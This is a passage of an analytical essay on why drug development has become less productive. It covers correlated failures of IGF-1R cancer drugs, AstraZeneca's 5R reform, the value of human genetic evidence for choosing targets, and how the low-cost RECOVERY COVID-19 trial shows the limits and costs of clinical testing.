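Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023), in *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, found 16 IGF-1R inhibitors that had entered 183 cancer trials between 2003 and 2021, with an estimated 12,396 patients. No regulator approved any of the drugs for cancer. The 129 trials covered by a commercial database cost an estimated $1.63 billion. The other 54 added to that total, but the researchers had to extrapolate their cost.

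The molecules were mostly good. They blocked the receptor, and patients generally tolerated them as single drugs. One of the antibodies, teprotumumab, was later approved for an eye condition linked to Graves' disease, so at least that drug could work in people. The mistake was more likely the idea that blocking IGF-1R would stop tumors.

Jentzsch and colleagues think the animal evidence should have raised doubts. They collected 62 published results from mice implanted with human tumors and treated with one of the drugs. In half of these, the drug reduced tumor growth by less than 50%. In many experiments, treatment also began before the tumors had properly taken hold, which made success easier than it would be in a patient. In most, researchers did not check whether the tumors grew back after treatment. In one case where they did, ganitumab reduced the growth of a prostate tumor by 92%, but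 the tumor grew back strongly once treatment stopped. None of the studies showed lasting cures.

Jentzsch and colleagues didn't compare the mouse results with those of cancer drugs that later succeeded. If successful drugs also reduced tumor growth by less than half in many experiments, the weak results for IGF-1R inhibitors would have been a poor reason to stop developing them. But companies tend to publish their better results, so the full evidence may have been weaker than the published half-and-half split. Scannell co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for his view that poor disease models hold the industry back.

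Others blame the trials. *The Role of the Insulin/IGF System in Cancer*, a 2015 review, cites experts who argued that IGF-1R was still a good target and that companies had failed to select suitable patients or combine the drugs well. Jentzsch and colleagues cite an earlier review suggesting that most of the trials did use biological markers to select patients. They also describe a drug that failed in colon cancer even though researchers had identified such markers for it in that disease.

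Another theory was that tumors escape by using the closely related insulin receptor. *The IGF signalling pathway in Wilms tumours*, a 2014 workshop report, describes how Astellas developed linsitinib to block both receptors. About 1,277 patients took part in its trials, and linsitinib failed too. Some narrow group of patients could still benefit, but after 183 trials the case for a broadly useful cancer drug is weak.

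### How much the tenth trial adds

Drugs that share a target share any mistake about that target, so their failures are correlated. Suppose ten drugs each have a 10% chance of working. If they rest on ten unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Now suppose that all ten act on the same target. There is a 20% chance that the target matters in the disease, and if it does, each drug has a 50% chance of working. Each drug's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one works falls to

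0.2 × (1 − 0.5^10) ≈ 20%

On average, one drug in ten succeeds in both cases. With a shared target, though, the successes come together or not at all.

Statisticians can convert correlated trials into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of trials and r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two. In the example r is 0.44, so researchers learn about as much from ten trials as they would from two independent ones about how often ideas of this kind succeed. A hundred trials would be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. The industry's failure statistics are therefore less informative than they look, because the 16 IGF-1R drugs count as 16 failures when they mostly reflect one mistaken idea.

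How soon companies should give up depends on how good their molecules are. The table compares the example above with one in which the target is more likely to be right, at 50%, but each molecule has only a 20% chance of working even if it is.

| Failures so far | Chance the next drug works, good molecules | Chance the next drug works, poor molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 8.9% |
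| 2 | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.9% |

Two failures are nearly enough to rule out a target if the molecules were good. It makes sense to keep trying for longer when the molecules are poor, because each failure could easily be due to the molecule instead of the target. Torcetrapib's side effects put CETP closer to the case of poor molecules. The IGF-1R drugs look more like good molecules, which makes their long run of trials harder to justify.

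A company can learn from a competitor's failure only if it waits for the result. The first IGF-1R trial began in 2003 and the first Phase III trials in 2008, so for at least five years nobody had a decisive answer. A company that waited would have fallen years behind if the idea had worked. Slow trials therefore encourage companies to test the same idea in parallel, even though most of those tests turn out to be redundant.

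### Bad tests or bad decisions?

Slow trials don't fully excuse the companies developing IGF-1R inhibitors, which mostly carried on after a clear warning. Pfizer abandoned figitumumab, one of the leading drugs, in 2010 after it failed in lung cancer trials. But according to Jentzsch and colleagues, the number of new IGF-1R trials each year kept rising until 2012, before dropping sharply. Some of those trials had probably been in preparation for a long time, and failure in lung cancer doesn't prove that a drug will fail in other cancers.

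Jentzsch and colleagues suspect that managers followed the herd because they were under pressure to fill their pipelines and were reassured by the number of competitors pursuing the same target. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of the managers' thinking. Commercial pressure also can't be the only cause, since universities, the US National Cancer Institute and other noncommercial sponsors ran 44 of the trials.

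The waste was also concentrated in a few drugs. By the paper's patient counts, trials of five of the 16 drugs enrolled 84% of the patients, while trials of the other 11 enrolled about 2,000 in total. Many of the companies therefore stopped while their programs were still small. Better judgment would have saved the most money in the few large programs.

The evidence of bad judgment is weaker for CETP, although Pfizer could have run a cheaper experiment before its large outcome trial. It used ultrasound to measure arterial plaque in about 1,200 patients over two years, and torcetrapib did not slow the plaque's growth. But this study ran alongside the outcome trial, and its results came out only after Pfizer had stopped the drug. Waiting for them before starting the outcome trial might have spared thousands of patients a harmful treatment.

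The companies that followed were more careful. Before starting REVEAL, Merck ran a trial of 1,623 people, about 800 of whom took anacetrapib, to check that the drug didn't raise blood pressure as torcetrapib had. A trial of this size can detect a known side effect but is far too small to show whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Artery scans aren't reliable enough to replace an outcome trial either. A study of 130 patients suggested that dalcetrapib was good for their arteries, but the drug showed no benefit in Roche's trial of nearly 16,000 patients.

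The two explanations also overlap, since Scannell and colleagues count a committee's judgment as one of the proxies. Better committees would probably have ended the IGF-1R programs sooner and saved hundreds of millions of dollars. But the savings would have produced new drugs only if the companies had spent them on better targets. In 2005, a cancer company looking for better targets would have had to rely largely on the same kinds of mouse experiments.

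## AstraZeneca's reform and human genetic evidence: choosing better before the trial

In 2010 AstraZeneca was putting unusually many candidates into trials and getting very few drugs out of them. It responded by developing fewer candidates and demanding better evidence for each, the opposite of what companies had done in the screening boom. If weak proxies limit the search, candidates chosen on better evidence should succeed more often, even if there are fewer of them.

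### Rewarding the wrong thing

AstraZeneca ranked second in the industry by the number of candidates it put into the clinic but second from last by launches, according to *Mene Pangalos, AstraZeneca*, IDEA Collider's interview with the executive who took over the company's early research in 2010. The company's review of its 2005–2010 projects helps explain the gap. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) describes how managers had judged teams by the number of compounds in active testing, so teams advanced anything that met minimal standards. An unusually large number of compounds passed Phase I, and then a disproportionate number failed in Phase II.

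*Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* reports that lack of efficacy accounted for 57% of project closures in Phase IIa, the small trials that look for a first sign of benefit, and 88% in Phase IIb, the larger trials that follow. In 40% of the efficacy failures, the teams said they had lacked either clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model.

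The company often couldn't learn from a failure. Pangalos recalls asking whether a failed schizophrenia drug had reached its target in the brain, and nobody knew. The backup molecules were little help because many were minor variations on the lead candidate, so testing them meant testing nearly the same thing again, as with the IGF-1R drugs. One project had seven backups, and all failed because of the same toxicology finding.

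Projects with better evidence failed less often. Where teams reported a known genetic link between target and disease, only 27% of Phase II projects had failed by the time of the review, compared with about 70% of Phase II programs across the industry. This comparison makes AstraZeneca look better than it should, because some of its projects were still running and could have failed later. The teams may also have rated their evidence with hindsight, since it is easy to remember having had doubts about a drug after it fails.

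### The 5R framework

AstraZeneca turned these findings into a checklist, the 5R framework.

| Heading | What a team has to show |
|---|---|
| Right target | Good reason, ideally from human genetics, to think that the target drives the disease |
| Right tissue | That the drug reaches its target and acts on it strongly enough, with a way to measure this in patients |
| Right safety | What harm the target and the molecule could each cause, and at what dose |
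| Right patient | Which patients are most likely to benefit, so that the company can test them first |
| Right commercial potential | Why anyone would prescribe or pay for the drug, given the treatments likely to exist at launch |

Four of these headings aim to make the proxies more informative, and the last deals with the rising standard set by existing drugs. The right-tissue requirement also makes failures more useful. If K-17's developers could have shown that it fully blocked the enzyme in patients' kidneys, they would have known that it failed because of the target, not the molecule.

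Pangalos calls the headings "bleeding obvious" and says the hard part was applying them consistently. The company stopped rewarding scientists for the number of candidates and began rewarding them for evidence that a drug acted as intended, for successful early trials, and for "good kills", meaning well-founded decisions to stop. A team could go ahead despite a gap in its evidence, but it had to test that weakness first. Pangalos's organization also shrank from about 5,000 people to 2,500.

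### From 4% to 19%

The share of AstraZeneca's candidates that made it from selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. In an article on Pangalos's departure from the company, Endpoints News reports that the industry average fell from 6% to 4% over the same period.

However, the company did not produce more drugs. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) points out that the number of molecules under study had dropped sharply while the number entering Phase III had stayed the same since 2010. If the number finishing Phase III also stayed the same, the company needed 21 candidates for four successes instead of 100, almost 80% fewer.

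This is still evidence that selection improved. If AstraZeneca had dropped candidates at random, the number reaching Phase III would have fallen in proportion. Instead, the company seems to have dropped mostly candidates that would have failed anyway. The extra candidates from the earlier period had added almost nothing to output, as expected in an evaluation-bound search.

The 5R framework's contribution to the increase is harder to determine. AstraZeneca's own staff calculated both success rates, and the company had reasons to want favorable results. It published the review while resisting a takeover bid from Pfizer, and its chief executive had promised that growth would return in 2018, the year the second set of results appeared.

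The 19% almost certainly combines the pass rates of different groups of drugs at different stages, including many that AstraZeneca had selected before the reform. Phases I to III take around six years, so few candidates selected in 2012 could have finished Phase III by 2016.

The number of successes is also small. If there were eight in each period, out of 200 candidates before the reform and 42 after it, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates would be about 2–8% and 10–33%. The improvement would probably be real, but it could be anywhere from modest to very large.

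Regression to the mean explains little of the rise to 19%. Companies tend to reform after an unusually bad run, and some of the bad luck would have ended anyway, but this would only have brought AstraZeneca back to an industry average of 4–6%. Selective attention is harder to rule out, because other drug companies also tried to fix their research, and a company whose success rate rose fivefold is more likely to publish an article about it.

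AstraZeneca also changed which diseases it worked on. From the end of 2012 it concentrated on cancer, respiratory disease and a group of heart, metabolic and kidney diseases, leaving less than 5% of the budget for neuroscience and infections. Brain diseases have the highest failure rates, according to *The endless frontier?*, a 2020 study of the whole industry, so moving away from them would have lowered AstraZeneca's failure rate. Concentrating on cancer would have raised it, since cancer drugs also fail unusually often. The same study found that failure rates had fallen across the industry at every stage, though not significantly in Phase III. If the study is right, AstraZeneca would have improved somewhat even without its reforms, but Endpoints News reports a falling average success rate for the industry.

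BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the results cover well-established targets and conventional drug types, where success is easier, and that novel biology would be a stronger test. *Six decades of evidence* points out that AstraZeneca changed its target selection, dose modeling, patient selection and safety tests together, so nobody can tell which change mattered. More recent evidence is limited. A Royal Society profile credits Pangalos with helping to raise productivity more than sixfold and launch over 20 medicines, but it doesn't explain how productivity was measured.

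### Inherited variation as a trial

Human genetics provides a broader test of the same idea, because researchers can compare thousands of programs across the industry.

K-17's developers couldn't tell whether their enzyme caused the scarring or was only a by-product of it. Suppose some people inherit a version of the gene that makes less of this enzyme. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, decades before any kidney disease, so the disease can't have caused the difference. If people with the low-enzyme version have less kidney failure, the enzyme probably contributes to the disease, and a drug that blocks it has a better chance of helping. The comparison is like a trial that randomly assigned people at conception to a weak, lifelong version of the drug.

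A common genetic variant can have a small effect even when a drug that targets the same protein has a large one, because the variant may change the protein's activity only slightly. Statins, for example, block the protein made by the gene HMGCR, and *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* describes how genetic studies later linked that gene to cholesterol.

### Computing relative success

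In 2015 Nelson and colleagues estimated that drugs with this kind of genetic support were about twice as likely to succeed in trials. The main update comes from Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. They worked in three steps:

1. They listed 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. Several drugs with the same target and disease count as one pair, so the IGF-1R inhibitors don't count as sixteen separate failures in the same cancer.
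2. They collected 81,939 links between a gene and a disease or other trait. Some are Mendelian, meaning that a fault in a single gene causes the disease. Most come from genome-wide association studies, which look for common variants that occur more often in people with the disease. Because these studies test so many variants, researchers accept a link only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than five times in 100 million. The variant often lies between genes, so a machine-learning model has to estimate which gene it affects.
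3. They counted a pair as genetically supported if the target's gene had a link to the same disease or a very similar one. This required a similarity of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on a standard medical vocabulary. Only 7.3% of the pairs qualified.

Relative success is then the success rate with genetic support divided by the success rate without it:

relative success = (successes with support ÷ pairs with support) ÷ (successes without support ÷ pairs without support)

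If 26 of 100 supported pairs and 100 of 1,000 unsupported pairs reach the market, relative success is 0.26 ÷ 0.10 = 2.6. Minikel and colleagues found the same overall figure between Phase I and launch.

The ratio of success rates with and without genetic support was higher, at 3.7, for Mendelian links, partly because researchers can be more confident that they have the right gene. It exceeded 2 in 11 of 17 disease areas, and 3 in blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. In most areas, genetic support made the least difference in Phase I and the most in Phases II and III. This pattern makes sense because genetic evidence mainly indicates whether the target matters in the disease, which companies usually don't find out until Phase II.

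Other studies also found an advantage for targets with genetic support. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, repeated the 2015 analysis with newer data and found a more than twofold advantage where the responsible gene was clear. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trials that stopped early were less likely than others to have genetic support (odds ratio 0.73). The 2.6 figure has been difficult to check because it depends on a commercial database, but *ct-validation*, published in October 2026, introduces an open tool and uses it to replicate the benchmark on the original data.

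### Twelve trials saved

The earlier example, in which an approval took about 12 entrants, shows what a relative success of 2.6 would save. Let the pass rates there stand for programs without genetic support: 50% in Phase I, 30% in Phase II and 54% from Phase III to approval. Their likelihood of approval is 8.1%, so with genetic support it would be

2.6 × 8.1% ≈ 21%

Most of the advantage comes in the later phases. If genetic support multiplies the Phase I pass rate by 1.1 and the other two rates by 1.54 each, for a combined factor of 2.6, the pass rates become 55%, 46% and 83%.

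| Phase | Entrants per approval, no genetic support | Entrants per approval, genetic support |
|---|---|---|
| I | 12.3 | 4.7 |
| II | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| III | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| All | 20.4 | 8.5 |

If each phase takes one trial, genetic support saves about 12 trials per approved drug. At the costs used earlier, the trials behind one approval would cost about $235 million instead of $490 million, in 2000 dollars. The time saved would be much smaller, because the successful drug still has to go through all three phases.

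If every drug program had genetic support, the industry's average success rate would rise by a factor of about 2.3. Programs with support succeed about 2.6 times as often as those without it, but about 7% of programs already have it, so the current average is about 1.11 times the unsupported rate (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.6), and 2.6 ÷ 1.11 is about 2.3. This would be a huge improvement by the standards of drug development, but it would offset only a little more than one of the roughly six halvings in Eroom's law, and most of the hundredfold increase in cost would remain.

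### Was the support there beforehand?

These calculations assume that genetic support would help just as much if companies used it to choose their targets. Most of the evidence is retrospective, because researchers usually discovered the genetic link after companies had started working on the target. The studies therefore show that successful targets were more likely to have genetic support, but they don't show that companies succeeded more often by using genetics to choose targets.

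A drug's success could also create genetic support for its target, if it led researchers to study that target more closely. Genome-wide studies limit this bias because they scan all genes without favoring known targets. The bias could still enter when researchers decide which gene a variant affects. The model that Minikel and colleagues used for this step was trained on examples in which scientists already considered the gene causal, and these may well include many well-known drug targets.

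King and colleagues tested for this by asking whether genetic evidence predicted later successes. It did for Mendelian links, but *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the prospective benefit is less certain for the more common kind of evidence. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from a genetic discovery to the first trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years to approval, so testing genetic evidence as a predictor is subject to the same delays as testing a drug.

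The 2.6 also reflects selection, because it describes only targets that companies had already judged worth taking into trials. It is not the chance that a randomly chosen genetic discovery leads to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that marketed drugs targeted four of the 19 genes with Mendelian links (21%) but only seven of the 862 found through genome-wide studies (under 1%), including the same four. Most of the 862 are untested rather than failed, so the true yield could be higher, but a company could not start 862 programs and expect a fifth of them to work.

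### Where genetics gives little guidance

In common diseases, hundreds of genes may each contribute a little, along with age, diet and chance. Even a correct link between a gene and a disease can leave out information a drug developer needs. Minikel and colleagues' analysis doesn't account for whether a gene variant makes its protein more or less active, so a supported target could need a drug that boosts it when chemists only know how to block it. Inherited differences also last a lifetime, while patients start treatment late. That may be why pelacarsen didn't prevent heart attacks, despite the genetic evidence for Lp(a).

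Genetics also says little about drugs that relieve symptoms. A painkiller can work well in arthritis without acting on anything that causes arthritis.

Companies have been slow to use existing genetic evidence. Only 4.8% of the target–disease pairs in active trials had inherited genetic support, against 4.2% of those that companies had abandoned, a difference that could be due to chance. *Disease stages and therapeutic hypotheses in two decades of neurodegenerative disease* (Mortberg, Vallabh and Minikel, 2022) examined 577 trials of new ideas in four brain diseases. About three quarters had no direct genetic support, and the supported share of all drug trials had not grown, although geneticists had found many more links.

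The unused evidence counts against the idea that researchers have run out of opportunities. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have taken only 1.1% of genetically supported gene-disease pairs into trials. More than 100,000 pairs remain untried, although many will involve genes that drugs can't target or that have too little effect on the disease to help patients.

### Who pays for a better disease model?

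A company that knows the right target must still predict what its molecule will do in patients. This prediction worked well in cystic fibrosis, in which a fault in one gene damages a channel that carries chloride through cell membranes. Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis*, which Scannell co-wrote, describes how Vertex restored the channel's function in cells from patients and then measured the salt in patients' sweat. The salt level changed within days, and the change predicted later improvement in the lungs. Vertex had a known cause, a realistic laboratory model and a fast measurement in people, all based on the same channel.

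Scannell argues that genetics has done much less to produce good models of common diseases. Someone would have to develop those models in other ways, and companies have little incentive to, because rivals share the benefit. Once an early trial shows that a new mechanism works in patients, competitors can make their own molecules for it without having paid for the model that led to it.

Suppose a good model of kidney scarring would cost $200 million to develop and be worth $60 million to each of six companies. It would be worth $360 million to them together, but none would build it alone. They could share the cost, but each would do better if the other five paid. Genetic evidence partly avoids this problem because governments and charities have funded much of the data. Minikel and colleagues, for instance, used UK Biobank, a health study of half a million volunteers that is open to researchers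 around the world.

Habit makes the problem worse. Scannell says a company typically uses an animal model because its contractor offers it or because "it's the one your PhD supervisor used". In 2018 companies had around 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, and Scannell says nearly everyone involved thought the models behind them were inadequate. Each compound could still be patented and, with luck, become a very profitable drug.

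## The RECOVERY trial: what happens when testing in people becomes cheap and fast

If companies can't easily get better disease models, another option is to make trials cheaper and faster. British researchers did this in 2020 with RECOVERY, a trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. They found that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives, and they published the result 95 days after the first patient joined. Doctors had already used dexamethasone for decades, so the advance came from better testing rather than a better supply of candidates.

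### A trial that busy hospitals could run

Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford led the trial. *The RECOVERY trial platform* (Glasziou and Tikkinen, 2021) reports that their team wrote the protocol, the plan for running the trial, in two days and enrolled the first patient nine days later, on 19 March 2020. Trials usually take months or years to get this far, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance.

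The protocol followed the model of ISIS-2, a trial from the 1980s that tested two treatments in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. ISIS-2 accepted almost any patient, collected very little data and counted deaths. Landray (2024), in *Evidence for the People*, remarks that "anyone can design a trial that nobody can do". Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) describe what the simpler design asked of a hospital:

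1. A doctor entered a few details about a consenting patient on a website, such as age, other major illnesses and whether the patient needed oxygen or a ventilator. The doctor also ruled out any treatment that was unsuitable or out of stock.
2. The website assigned the patient at random to usual care alone, or to usual care plus one of the remaining treatments.
3. Staff gave the treatment as part of normal care. There was no placebo, so everyone knew who was getting what.
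4. Staff filled in one online form when the patient left hospital, died or reached day 28. National health records supplied most of the rest.

The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. The trial had no placebo, so doctors' hopes could have influenced judgments of whether patients felt better, but they could hardly influence a count of deaths.

The trial began with four drugs and one control group twice as large as each drug group. With 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care, such a trial would need 12,000 patients. Each comparison would be as precise as a separate trial with about 2,670 patients in each of two groups. Four separate trials of that size would need more than 21,000 patients, so sharing the control group reduces the number of patients needed by over 40%.

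Later, patients could also enter several comparisons at once, for example in the aspirin group of one and the control group of another. The team added new treatments and dropped old ones as results came in, a design researchers call a platform trial.

### The dexamethasone result

By 8 June 2020 the trial had enrolled 11,303 patients. The dexamethasone comparison included 2,104 who received the drug and 4,321 who received usual care.

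| Breathing support at entry | Deaths, dexamethasone | Deaths, usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them. A trial a tenth of the size would have included only about 100 people on ventilators, and a 12-percentage-point difference in deaths between such small groups could easily have been luck.

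Before the result, many guidelines advised against steroids, yet some hospitals gave them to as many as half of their COVID-19 patients. The first report appeared on 22 June, before the last patients had reached day 28, and the complete data later confirmed its finding.

RECOVERY (2025) lists fifteen COVID-19 treatments with clear results, five of which saved lives. Besides dexamethasone, RECOVERY's *Development Safety Update Report* (2026) identifies these as tocilizumab and baricitinib, which calm the immune system, and two antibody treatments against the virus. The remaining ten showed no clear benefit at 28 days, including aspirin, colchicine, azithromycin and plasma from recovered patients. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many people had hoped would work, was also among the ten. After six months, 33.3% of the patients who got it had died, compared with 30.2% of those who didn't.

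Some of the ten had a much fairer test than others. The aspirin comparison included nearly 15,000 patients, but the one for the antiviral nirmatrelvir-ritonavir included only 137, far too few to rule out a useful effect.

The success rate of one in three is close to the 28% of drug programs that pass Phase II. The comparison is loose, because RECOVERY tested drugs whose safety was already known, but they had to prevent deaths to count as successes. Still, it suggests that the researchers were not much better than drug companies at choosing drugs that work. Their wrong choices mattered less because the trial produced results so quickly.

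RECOVERY is therefore good evidence that testing can be what limits drug discovery. But COVID-19 was a new disease, so nobody had used up the easy discoveries, and the first drugs didn't have to improve on an effective treatment. Equally cheap trials in a disease that researchers have studied for fifty years would probably find less.

### Where the savings came from

Landray puts RECOVERY's cost at roughly $500 per patient, compared with about $41,000 in pivotal trials, the large ones companies run to win approval. At that rate, the total for RECOVERY's 49,000 patients works out to about $25 million, or $1.4 million for each of the 18 treatments he counts. At $41,000 per patient, the trial would have cost about $2 billion.

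The true difference in efficiency is probably smaller than eightyfold. The health service already had research nurses in its hospitals, and Landray doesn't say whether the $500 includes their pay. Patients also needed only 28 days of follow-up, while a company testing a new drug may have to see its patients repeatedly for years. The Institute for Progress (2024), a US think tank, accepts that some trials are unavoidably expensive, for example when a new biologic requires small-batch manufacturing, close supervision and many blood samples.

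Landray argues that neither the use of old drugs nor Britain's National Health Service (NHS) explains the saving. The trial also tested antibodies that no regulator had yet approved, and it enrolled more than 1,500 people in Asia and Africa, but they made up only about 3% of the total. Their enrollment shows that hospitals elsewhere could follow the protocol, but not that a country without the NHS could have enrolled 11,000 people in under three months.

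Much of the cost of a conventional trial looks avoidable. Landray cites estimates that monitoring and auditing account for 25–40% of a trial's budget, and says a typical trial may use 20 software systems. The consent documents for four large COVID-19 trials averaged 8,000 words, partly because institutions use them to protect against lawsuits. But even a trial with no monitoring would cost at least $24,600 per patient if everything else stayed the same. RECOVERY cost so little only because the team cut almost everything at once: visits, samples, forms and length of follow-up.

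The Century of Biology reports Regeneron co-founder George Yancopoulos's claim that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. This compares a typical figure with an extreme one, and some modern treatments are expensive to make, but biology alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise.

### The same trial without the emergency

RECOVERY still runs, and it now tests treatments for influenza and other kinds of pneumonia. Comparing its recruitment rates across diseases can show how much of its speed came from the design. The COVID-19 comparison of dexamethasone enrolled 6,425 patients in 81 days, or about 79 a day. A comparison of the same drug in ordinary pneumonia opened in January 2024 and had enrolled 1,812 by the end of March 2026, or about 2.2 a day. Recruitment was 36 times slower, even though the trial had kept its simple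 design and expanded to fourteen other countries.

Ordinary pneumonia is common, so a shortage of patients is unlikely to be the main reason other trials are slower than RECOVERY. In 2020 the UK's chief medical officers told doctors to use unproven COVID-19 treatments within a trial wherever possible, and approvals that normally take months took days. An existing network of research nurses could give RECOVERY priority over other work. Many hospitals will do this for a pandemic, but they can't give every trial priority.

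Even in RECOVERY, only about 15% of eligible patients joined, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* (Gkekas, Ronaldson and Parker, 2025). If 30% had joined, the dexamethasone comparison might have enrolled enough patients in roughly half the time.

Deaths are also rarer in the new pneumonia comparison, at about 5% of patients compared with about a quarter in the COVID-19 comparison, which greatly increases the number of patients it needs.

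### Why half the effect needs four times the patients

RECOVERY's steering committee planned for 20% of patients to die under usual care and wanted to detect a fall to 16%. It set two standards: a difference this convincing should arise by chance no more than 1% of the time, and the trial should have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. With a control group twice as large as the drug group, the standard formula is

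patients given the drug = (2.58 + 1.28)² × [p(1 − p) ÷ 2 + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the death rate under usual care and q is the death rate on the drug. The 2.58 and 1.28 come from the two standards. With p at 20% and q at 16%, the formula gives about 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care, the same numbers the committee chose.

| Deaths under usual care | Deaths on the drug | Patients on the drug | Patients on usual care | Total |
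|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 18% | 8,500 | 16,900 | 25,400 |
| 5% | 4% | 9,200 | 18,500 | 27,700 |

In the second row the drug prevents half as many deaths, and the trial needs slightly more than four times as many patients. The number depends on the *square* of the difference p − q, so halving the difference multiplies it by four. (The small excess arises because a death rate of 18% is a little more variable than one of 16%.)

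The pneumonia comparison is so difficult because deaths are rarer. In the third row, the drug prevents a fifth of deaths, as in the first row, but the trial needs 27,700 people. Enrolling them at 2.2 patients a day would take more than thirty years. The trial could finish much sooner if dexamethasone has a larger effect in pneumonia or if recruitment speeds up.

No regulator or manager can change this arithmetic, but a lower cost per patient makes large trials more affordable. Detecting the smaller effect in the second row would cost about $1 billion at $41,000 per patient and about $13 million at $500. Conventional trials may therefore miss many modest but worthwhile benefits.

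### The shortest trial for a three-year outcome

Suppose a drug's benefit takes three years to appear, as it might for a kidney drug like K-17. Even if unlimited money let a company enroll every patient on the same day and analyze the results the day follow-up ended, the trial would still take three years.

A more realistic minimum is the time RECOVERY took, which was nine days to start, 81 to enroll and 14 to report. For comparison, we assume a conventional trial takes 30 months for these steps.

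| | 28-day outcome | Three-year outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional trial | 31 months | 66 months |
| Trial at RECOVERY's pace | 4 months | 39 months |
| Everything instant except follow-up | 28 days | 36 months |

The same improvement in organization makes the trial with the 28-day outcome seven times faster, but the one with the three-year outcome only 1.7 times faster. If researchers needed each result before designing the next drug, they could complete about 27 rounds in a decade with the 28-day outcome and three with the three-year outcome, even if designing the drugs took no time.

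A trial can sometimes finish sooner by enrolling more patients. If 3% of patients have a heart attack each year and a trial needs to observe 900 heart attacks, it can follow 10,000 people for three years or 30,000 people for one. But this only works if the drug starts preventing heart attacks almost immediately. Lower LDL cholesterol takes time to show its full benefit, and a one-year trial can't show whether a drug that slows scarring prevents kidney failure in patients whose kidneys would have lasted three years without it. It would also miss any harm that takes two years to develop.

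A valid surrogate endpoint would avoid the wait, but the CETP inhibitors and pelacarsen show how hard it is to know which surrogates are valid. Some of the delay in establishing them is organizational. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, and blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process more than the science. She also cites a study that found blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts short-term surrogates, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumors. Differences in the science could explain part of that gap.

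### Which costs could fall

Most parts of a trial combine some costs that people could change with others that they can't.

| Part of the trial | Set by rules and organization | Set by biology and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Contracts, ethics reviews, uncertainty about what regulators want | Time to make the drug and check its basic safety |
| Enrolling | Long consent forms, too few hospitals taking part | How many people have the disease |
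| Number of patients | Separate control groups for every drug | Size of the effect and frequency of the outcome |
| Follow-up | Unnecessary visits and measurements | Time until benefit or harm appears |
| Checking data | Duplicate records and routine audits | Little |

For trials in slow diseases, the features of RECOVERY most worth copying are its short forms, its use of existing health records and its shared control group. If simpler methods cut the cost per participant by 90%, a late osteoporosis trial would cost $50–100 million instead of $500 million to $1 billion. That might persuade companies to develop osteoporosis drugs again, although they would still have to wait years for enough fractures to occur.

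Shared control groups are also harder to arrange between companies. RECOVERY's organizers were academics who could choose the drugs and publish the failures. Competing companies would have to agree on patients, outcomes and timing, and accept direct comparisons between their drugs.

### Reforms since RECOVERY

Other platform trials have also produced useful results. The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial had enrolled more than 14,000 COVID-19 patients in over 30 countries by January 2021, but logistical difficulties then interrupted recruitment. In June 2026, REMAP-CAP reported that the flu drug oseltamivir, long used in intensive care, may harm critically ill patients (discussed in Communicable's *Does oseltamivir harm critically ill patients?*). In July, RECOVERY decided to keep including critically ill patients in its own tests of flu drugs.

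A broader reform program, Clinical Trial Abundance, began in the United States in 2024. Ruxandra Teslo, who helped found it, co-wrote its opening essay, *The case for clinical trial abundance*, under her full surname (Chertman and Tesloianu, 2024). The essay uses the example of dapagliflozin, which the FDA approved for diabetes in 2014 but not for heart failure until 2020 or kidney disease until 2021, although its safety was already well known. Trials inside ordinary care work especially well for existing drugs like this, whose safety is established but which need testing for new uses.

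The program's proposals include shorter consent forms, better pay for volunteers, shared trial platforms for rare diseases and monitoring that concentrates on errors that could affect patients or results. Permission alone may not be enough to change how companies monitor trials. The FDA has signaled since 2013 that it accepts this cheaper, more targeted monitoring, but the Institute for Progress says attempts at reform have so far achieved little relative to the problem. Companies have a reason to check too much, because doing so only wastes money, while checking too little risks a rejected application.

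Reformers also point to faster early trials abroad. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Teslo reports that sites there begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American sites, but her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. The FDA's Karim Mikhail writes in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that Phase I trials may take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. This compares an American maximum with a single Chinese figure, so the typical gap may be smaller.

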